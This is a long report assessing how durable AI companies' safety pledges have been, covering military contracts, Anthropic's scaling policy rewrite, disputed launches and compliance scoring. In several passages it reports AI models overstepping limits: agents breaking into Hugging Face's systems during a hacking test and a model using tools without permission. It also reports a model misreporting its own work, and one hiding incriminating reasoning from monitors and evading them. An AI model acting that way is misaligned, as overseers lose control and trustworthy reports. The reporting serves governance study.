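But Amodei had described this gap publicly on 26 February, the day before OpenAI signed. His statement explained that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic had reportedly asked the Pentagon for a guarantee on this, and it was one of the issues that ended their talks. So someone at OpenAI had either missed a widely read statement by its main rival, or known about the gap and failed to close it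 by Friday.

By Monday the Pentagon had accepted language on a point that had helped end its talks with Anthropic. It had just dropped one supplier and probably gave way because it didn't want to lose the next to a public revolt, rather than because three days of legal thought had changed its mind. If so, publicity closed a gap in the contract that a longer, private negotiation might have left open.

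Both explanations may be partly right. With two more weeks, OpenAI's lawyers might have insisted on the broker clause from the start, but no one can test this.

### Was the amendment signed, and does it still stand?

Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the additions but not formally signed them. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, appear in "our signed agreement". That statement doesn't establish whether the March sentences on bought data, or the exclusion of the NSA, have been signed.

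The released papers don't settle it either. The latest OpenAI document that The Intercept describes is dated 27 February, three days before the additions, and the military blacked out the document's whole section on "System Oversight". The status of one released version of the contract is also disputed. It calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down a military request. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that this was the signed text, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the text was a draft and that the company rejected the clause.

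On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) lists OpenAI among them. The Pentagon described the terms as "any lawful use", but the contracts were still unpublished by July, as Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter to the companies. The May agreement may have kept OpenAI's March additions or replaced them.

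The additions were probably signed. OpenAI had published them as part of the agreement, and a Pentagon official had defended them to Axios, so quietly leaving them out would have been a strange risk for either side. It is much less certain that they are in force today, and there is no good way to check whether the pledge lasted from March to December.

### Anthropic's refusal and what it cost

Anthropic's two limits predated the ultimatum. Amodei wrote that the company's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the limits had not hindered the military's use of its models. The blogger thezvi notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the original contract had no "all lawful use" clause and that such clauses are unusual in defence contracts.

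The consequences for Anthropic came quickly. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, so most customers could ignore it. Amodei also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

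Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rests on a defence procurement statute and the other on a wider procurement law from 2018.

Anthropic has been winning the California case over the first of these. A judge provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March. In late August the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

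Anthropic has been losing its case in Washington, DC, over the second designation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so the Pentagon can go on removing Claude.

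The majority's reasoning could affect how other companies draft military usage terms in 2027. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic's ability to enforce a limit through the model itself therefore counted against it. OpenAI is a different company with a different history, but its case for its own deal rests on the same kind of ability, since it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software.

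Anthropic's limits therefore survived about as hard a test as any AI usage term has faced. Two companies are too few to show that older, calmer pledges last longer than hurried ones. Anthropic may have cared more about these two limits, or had more to lose with its staff and customers by giving way. It does sometimes drop commitments, as it did that same month with the unilateral pause commitment in its scaling policy.

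The limit on autonomous weapons also depends on the current state of the technology. Amodei objects to mass surveillance on principle, but he opposes autonomous weapons in the statement because today's models aren't reliable enough and the proper guardrails "don't exist today". He allows that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. If the models improve enough, Anthropic could drop this limit without contradicting itself, so a forecaster should give the two limits different odds of lasting.

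### Anthropic's other military work

Critics say the two limits leave out most of what matters. In its 2025 contract, Anthropic, like the other three companies, agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", and the contract language mentions autonomous systems as an area of work. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI announced firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing those contracts.

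The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that, after Hegseth's ban, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept says a strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether anyone had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he did not know. According to thezvi, Anthropic had no objection to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

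None of this breaks either limit. A person who reads a target list from Claude and then orders a strike is still in the loop, and the limits never ruled out surveillance of foreigners. Amodei is open about both. But the criticism does affect how much credit the limits deserve for lasting. They were narrow enough that, until January 2026, the military could do nearly everything it wanted within them. A chief executive who can't say whether the model helped choose a particular target may also have trouble finding out whether a customer has broken one of the limits.

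### Grok's image limits

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women, and some of minors, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

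The company settled these rules in days, under pressure from governments and the public, and the first revision made them stricter, but Grok did not reliably follow them. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in a second round late that month.

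The reporters were using the Grok chatbot, while the promise of 14 January concerned Grok's public account on X, where the flood of images had slowed. The company may therefore have kept the literal terms of its promise. Someone tracking only the text of the rule would have recorded a commitment that was strengthened within a week and still in force, and would have missed the images the reporters got from the chatbot.

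### Anthropic's June policy on researchers

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reports that one of the accompanying policies "discreetly hamstrung" researchers who used the model to create competing AI models. Dent also reports that by 11 June, Anthropic had told Wired it was walking the policy back.

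A product launch set the deadline here, and researchers' anger seems to have forced the change. Their anger is understandable, because a researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad if the model may have been secretly giving poor help.

It is debatable whether this was the reversal of a safety commitment. A company might limit help with building AI because it worries about how fast AI is improving or because it wants to limit competition, and the same rule would serve either purpose. A simple count of reversals would group this case with a company dropping a test for biological weapons, though the two have little in common. A restriction that users can't see is also unlikely to last, however carefully it was designed, because it isn't really tested until they find out about it.

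### Google's weapons pledge

Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after its employees protested against its military work. In March 2018, journalists reported that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. On 7 June, Google's chief executive published *AI at Google: our principles* (Pichai, 2018), which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

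Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. The removal was part of a wider retreat from military bans recorded by the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies. OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses about a year earlier without announcing the change.

Three months is a little long for a hurried pledge, but a crisis plainly forced this one, and Google had good reason to publish something before the protests got worse. The pledge did remarkably well for one made this way. Google also gave up some military business, at least for a while. It let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, which makes it harder to tell how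 much it gave up because of the pledge.

Changed circumstances explain the end of Google's 2018 promise better than bad drafting does. If Google had forgotten some important exception in 2018, its engineers would have run into the problem long before 2025. In their post announcing the revised principles, Google's James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and about democracies working together on national security. Employee protest, which had extracted the promise, was also a much weaker threat by 2025. In April 2024, Google had fired dozens of workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

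Google signed its Pentagon prototype contract in July 2025, five months after dropping the list, and was one of the eight companies in the classified agreements of May 2026.

A study that followed pledges for three years, or even six, would have counted this one as a success. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 are all less than four years old, so it is hard to judge whether they will last.

### What reaches the news

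Journalists wrote about these cases because something dramatic happened in them, such as a company reversing a policy or a chief executive calling a deal sloppy. They have little reason to report that a company kept its policy for another year. If Google had kept its list of forbidden applications, few people outside the company would be discussing it now.

Besides making all pledges look fragile, selective press coverage can make hurried pledges look less durable than deliberated ones when they aren't. Suppose companies make 100 pledges of each kind and weaken 20 of each within three years. Hurried pledges often follow a scandal that readers remember, so reporters cover 15 of the 20 hurried pledges that were weakened. They cover only 5 of the 20 deliberated ones, which concern little-known policies. A researcher who relies on press reports will find 15 hurried cases and 5 deliberated ones,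 and may conclude that haste triples the risk, even though 20% of each kind were weakened.

The bias can also run the other way, because reporters can't cover a change in a contract they have never seen, and military contracts are mostly secret. The public can't tell whether the Pentagon and OpenAI kept or dropped the March additions in May, so the public count of either quiet survivals or reversals is one too low.

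Case reports are still useful for finding out how a change came about, such as who called whom and when, but they can't supply a base rate. That requires starting with a complete list of the pledges made by a certain date and following every one, including the unremarkable ones.

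## Case reports: safety frameworks when a model launch tests them

A safety framework does little to constrain a company until it has a model that it wants to release but can't yet make safe. Most of the big developers had months to write their frameworks and no customer deadline to meet, so these documents are much closer to deliberated pledges than the Pentagon contracts were. If time to think makes a pledge more likely to last, the benefit should show when a launch tests the framework.

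### How Anthropic's pause commitment worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help somebody build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models it had then. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, and planned to define them once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

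Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Suppose tests in March show that a new model could help make a weapon, and the filter that blocks such requests won't be ready until June. Under the policy, Anthropic must delay the release until June, even if a rival releases a similar model in April.

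*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' conduct. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

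### What changed before the May 2025 launch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated public list of the policy's versions, which includes an account of how well the company followed the policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and one set wasn't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic thought these problems posed minimal risk, and decided that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush them.

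These were small lapses, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. The next change is harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, when it was about to need ASL-3 for the first time, Anthropic amended a footnote on which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The rules had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

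This was a material change by Zhu's definitions, because it narrowed the commitment's scope, but not a silent one, because Anthropic described it accurately in its own list. Anthropic called it a "minor revision". That seems to understate the change, since a skilled employee with a grudge is one of the more obvious threats to a valuable file.

Engineers preparing for the launch may have noticed that the old footnote committed the company to more than anyone had intended. Or the company may have found that it couldn't meet the standard in time and lowered it. Timing would normally help distinguish bad drafting from reluctance to comply, but staff tend to first apply a safety framework just before a launch, which is also when it becomes hard to meet.

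### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning it could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier.

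Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the pause commitment. Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum the same day, but the rewrite was far too elaborate to be a response to it. The table compares the main terms, following Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No promise to pause |
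| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Duties begin when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Duties begin when AI can fit two years of progress into one |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A published "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
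| Reports on risk | Mainly on individual models | An overall report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post the same day. The thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the highest levels alone. It cited the research institute RAND, whose toughest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

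The deciding reason for the change was probably that, at the higher levels, the safe response might have been to stop work for a year or more while rivals carried on. Uncertainty about test results doesn't explain the change alone, because Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty over ASL-3. The safe response was manageable then, and Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution, at what it called "reasonable costs".

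Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a more worrying reason. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. But if finding a relevant capability could halt the company's main product, and the finding is a matter of judgment, the people judging have a strong reason to conclude that the model lacks it. A company could keep a pause commitment in force for years and never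 pause, without technically breaking it. The decision on Claude Opus 4.6 was the kind of close call that Karnofsky was worried about.

Anthropic also considered keeping the commitment by defining ASL-4 so loosely that the company would always comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic had published three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, which it could have done without any policy. Version 3.2 was more substantial. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat Anthropic was worried about.

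### Was it a broken promise?

Many people outside the company thought so. The critic thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that others had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. The old text had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but Anthropic staff had often spoken as if the pause were binding. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the sceptic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

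Neither critic wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that it should still answer for having made the promise. thezvi credited the company for announcing the change in advance rather than waiting until it needed to break the rule. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like", but argued that the new commitments still carried some weight, especially those on transparency.

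Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, disliked the update at first but then warmed to it. They still think losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a famous promise would have caused an outcry that an alarming risk report won't. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and note that Anthropic mostly grades itself. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

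They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the update made AI development much more dangerous, but it doesn't answer the people who believed Hubinger. It also suggests that the commitment lasted 29 months mainly because no model had forced Anthropic to decide whether to pause.

### Rules that depend on competitors

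A promise can reasonably depend on what competitors do. If one careful company stops while four careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company will have less influence. But what the company does while it waits for the others matters a great deal.

When companies make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do, the level they start at can decide where they end up, even if they all keep their promises. Suppose four companies have strong safeguards, and each promises to keep them unless a rival goes without. If they all keep that promise, all four safeguards stay strong. But if all four start with weak safeguards, and each promises to adopt strong ones once its rivals do, they can all keep their promises while their safeguards stay weak.

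Anthropic's rewrite of its policy moved the company from the first arrangement towards the second. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, Anthropic starts lower and adopts the stronger measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better, if it can do so at a similar cost. This could lead to improvements, but only after a competitor has adopted better safeguards.

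The old arrangement was also fragile, because one careless company could release all the others from their commitments. If a company has three rivals, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance per year of dropping its safeguards, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one did, the first company could lower its own safeguards without breaking or editing its policy. A forecaster therefore has to consider the least careful company in the industry as well as the one that made the promise.

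Anthropic rewrote the policy without having used the exception. Williams and Freund suggest a good reason not to use it, which is that the company would have been tempted to call its own addition to the risk small even when it wasn't. But the exception at least required somebody else to reach the danger first, as thezvi points out, and Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach it.

### Three disputed launches

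Rewriting a safety framework takes months and attracts headlines. Gallagher describes three launches where the company didn't change its framework but, in the Midas Project's view, failed to follow it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Steven Adler,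 a former OpenAI safety researcher, and thezvi concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its reading makes the safeguards depend on a finding about long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for this, so it can't reliably make that finding.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google said that it had done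 more safety tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

Google's first answer is weak because the rule depends on how well the updated system performs, regardless of the underlying model. The second answer is better. If Google ran the extra tests before launch, it may have done what its framework required, since testing a model and publishing the results are separate duties. But nobody outside Google could check, in the week that mattered, whether it had run those tests.

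The third company, xAI, published its framework in August 2025, six months late. The framework set an unusually precise limit, ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models will say things they don't believe when pushed to. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous writing and running code than chatting, which seems right. If xAI had intended an exception for coding models, it could have included one in the framework. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

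The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to check than whether 71.9 is more than 50, because it requires a close reading of two long documents. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Those people also have to interpret the framework, usually when a finished model is awaiting release.

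Like press reports, a watchdog's findings can't show how often companies ignore their frameworks. But a study that only compared versions of the frameworks would miss all three disputes.

### OpenAI's August pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work.

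OpenAI also paused some training of the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

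OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week halt to the break-in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't seem to have required the halt. Its April 2025 text requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, the level above. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and when it wrote the framework it had apparently not expected a model at that level to attack another company during testing.

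The framework did affect the next model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the night before, the company had concluded it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It therefore paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. The framework worked as it was supposed to, because the company had decided in advance what would count as dangerous and acted within a day on a result that was still uncertain. Anthropic had cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for giving up its pause commitment.

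OpenAI attributed the hold on the largest run to the break-in, the evidence about Astra and the speed of its own research, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The delay was real but fairly short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, gave Astra a Critical rating on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on a model over hacking risks, but noted that Astra's original release date was unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much time OpenAI gave up.

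OpenAI did spend the time on safeguards. In tests based on the break-in, Sol without its usual protections tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a measure meant only for show. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, as its framework allows it to.

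Commercial motives could have pushed either way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down. Investors like new products, but they are presumably wary of a company whose agents break into other companies.

### The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.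 OpenAI's explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

It is less clear which bar that was. The framework's thresholds are for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, whereas both reasons Jain gave were about behaviour. The two could be linked, because a model with Critical hacking ability needs safeguards against unauthorised actions, and a model that ignores its limits would undermine them. But the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's staff compared the new model with the old one, saw that it was worse, and decided not to ship it, which they could have done without any framework.

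Outside researchers mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight so that such decisions wouldn't depend on the company alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

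OpenAI also gave up less by halting than it might seem, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and its customers already had a new flagship model. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its next release, on 17 November, seven weeks after the halt. Caution was also unusually popular at the time. The White House accord came the day after OpenAI's announcement. A better test would come if OpenAI found flaws in a model it badly needed just after a rival had overtaken it.

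### What the drafting time bought

Time helped companies most when they used it to prepare, which a company writing its first rule in the week of a crisis can't do. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 rules in detail about twenty months before it needed them, and it says the policy pushed it to build the filters the rules required. OpenAI had already defined Critical hacking ability when Astra's results came in, so its staff didn't have to write a definition overnight with a launch at stake.

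Another six months of work on ASL-4 in 2023 would probably have produced only a longer guess. But if OpenAI meant its safeguards to apply only to autonomous models, it had time to add a sentence saying so, which would have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The same goes for xAI and coding models.

Drafting time can't explain why Anthropic kept one commitment in its policy and dropped another. The first version contained both the ASL-3 rules and the pause commitment, so the company had equally long to think about each. It has kept the ASL-3 rules, with minor cuts, and now promises to maintain those protections whatever its rivals do. It dropped the pause commitment before any model had triggered it. The ASL-3 rules proved manageable, but Anthropic came to believe that a pause would require too great a sacrifice. This is only one document, but it fits the theory that a pledge's survival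 depends more on what the company must give up to keep it than on how carefully it was written. Version 3.0 was also written carefully, and months of deliberation can just as easily produce a good argument for dropping a promise.

OpenAI wrote its August rules in a hurry, within weeks of a break-in, but they are stricter in places than the framework it had been refining since 2023. For example, they require monitoring during training for models as capable as Sol, without waiting for a Critical rating. OpenAI has said it will add the new safeguards to the framework. Until it does, the company could cut the monitoring, and save a good deal of computing, without editing the framework.

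## Pledges made to governments, scored against what companies did

Pledges to governments are easier to count than most, because the government usually publishes a list of signatories and researchers can check every one. Several groups have done this for AI pledges since 2023. Their scores are the closest thing to a base rate, but they mostly measure whether companies complied, not whether the commitments lasted.

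### How compliance scoring works

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Most of the eight commitments were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided all eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

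Two of the researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company largely controlled its own score. Each researcher gave a 1 or a 0 to all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments.

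A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Suppose two companies each do 20 of the 30 things, but one publishes evidence of 18 and the other of 9. They score 60 and 30 per cent, despite keeping the same number of promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the tests. DeepSeek would get no credit for those tests under this scoring method.

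The rule is a little harsh, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend it by noting that the companies made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. They also found that, for each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have published something without helping anyone steal model weights.

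Scores can also be too high. The best average, 92 per cent, was for watermarking, but many companies earned those points because they did not make audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would do anyway to sell their products. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

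### The 2023 White House commitments

The companies averaged 52 per cent in the published version of the study by Wang and colleagues. The companies signed in three rounds, and scores differ a lot between rounds.

| Round | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 43 |
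| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

(The study's text gives 45 per cent for the September round, but the scores it lists for those eight companies average 43.)

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each scoring two out of three points. Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable secrecy, since describing defences in detail also helps attackers.

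The next-lowest score was 34 per cent, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here because the commitment was to offer bounties or prizes, which can't attract reports unless outsiders know about them.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

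The companies' commitments to the Biden administration remained in place after it ended, even though the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. All 16 companies would have received full marks if a researcher had scored only whether the commitments lasted.

### Hurry, size or the kind of company

The rounds are a weak test of how hurry affects commitments. All the companies signed nearly the same text, so comparing them can't show what a more slowly drafted text would have achieved.

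The September companies could read the July text for seven weeks before they joined, and Apple could read it for a year, yet these later signers scored much lower than the first seven. This is evidence against the idea that companies fell short because they signed before thinking about what they could deliver. Apple had only five months between signing and the scoring, which may explain part of its 13 per cent, but the September companies had more than 15 months, only seven weeks less than the first group.

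Size doesn't explain the gap either. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while Anthropic, a young start-up in 2023, came second. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are also very large, and they scored about 50 per cent.

The high scorers all train the most advanced models. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, and averaged 74 per cent. The other ten averaged about 40 per cent. Inflection is the only company that helps to separate the effect of signing early from that of membership, because it signed in July but wasn't a member. It scored 37 per cent, the same as four of the September signers. This is thin evidence, especially as Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

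Membership itself probably raised the scores a little, since companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum. But the main reason is probably one that Wang and colleagues suggest, that the commitments better fitted the first group's existing business. A promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models, and such a company scored zero on it. The scores therefore partly measure how much of the pledge a company was already doing when it signed.

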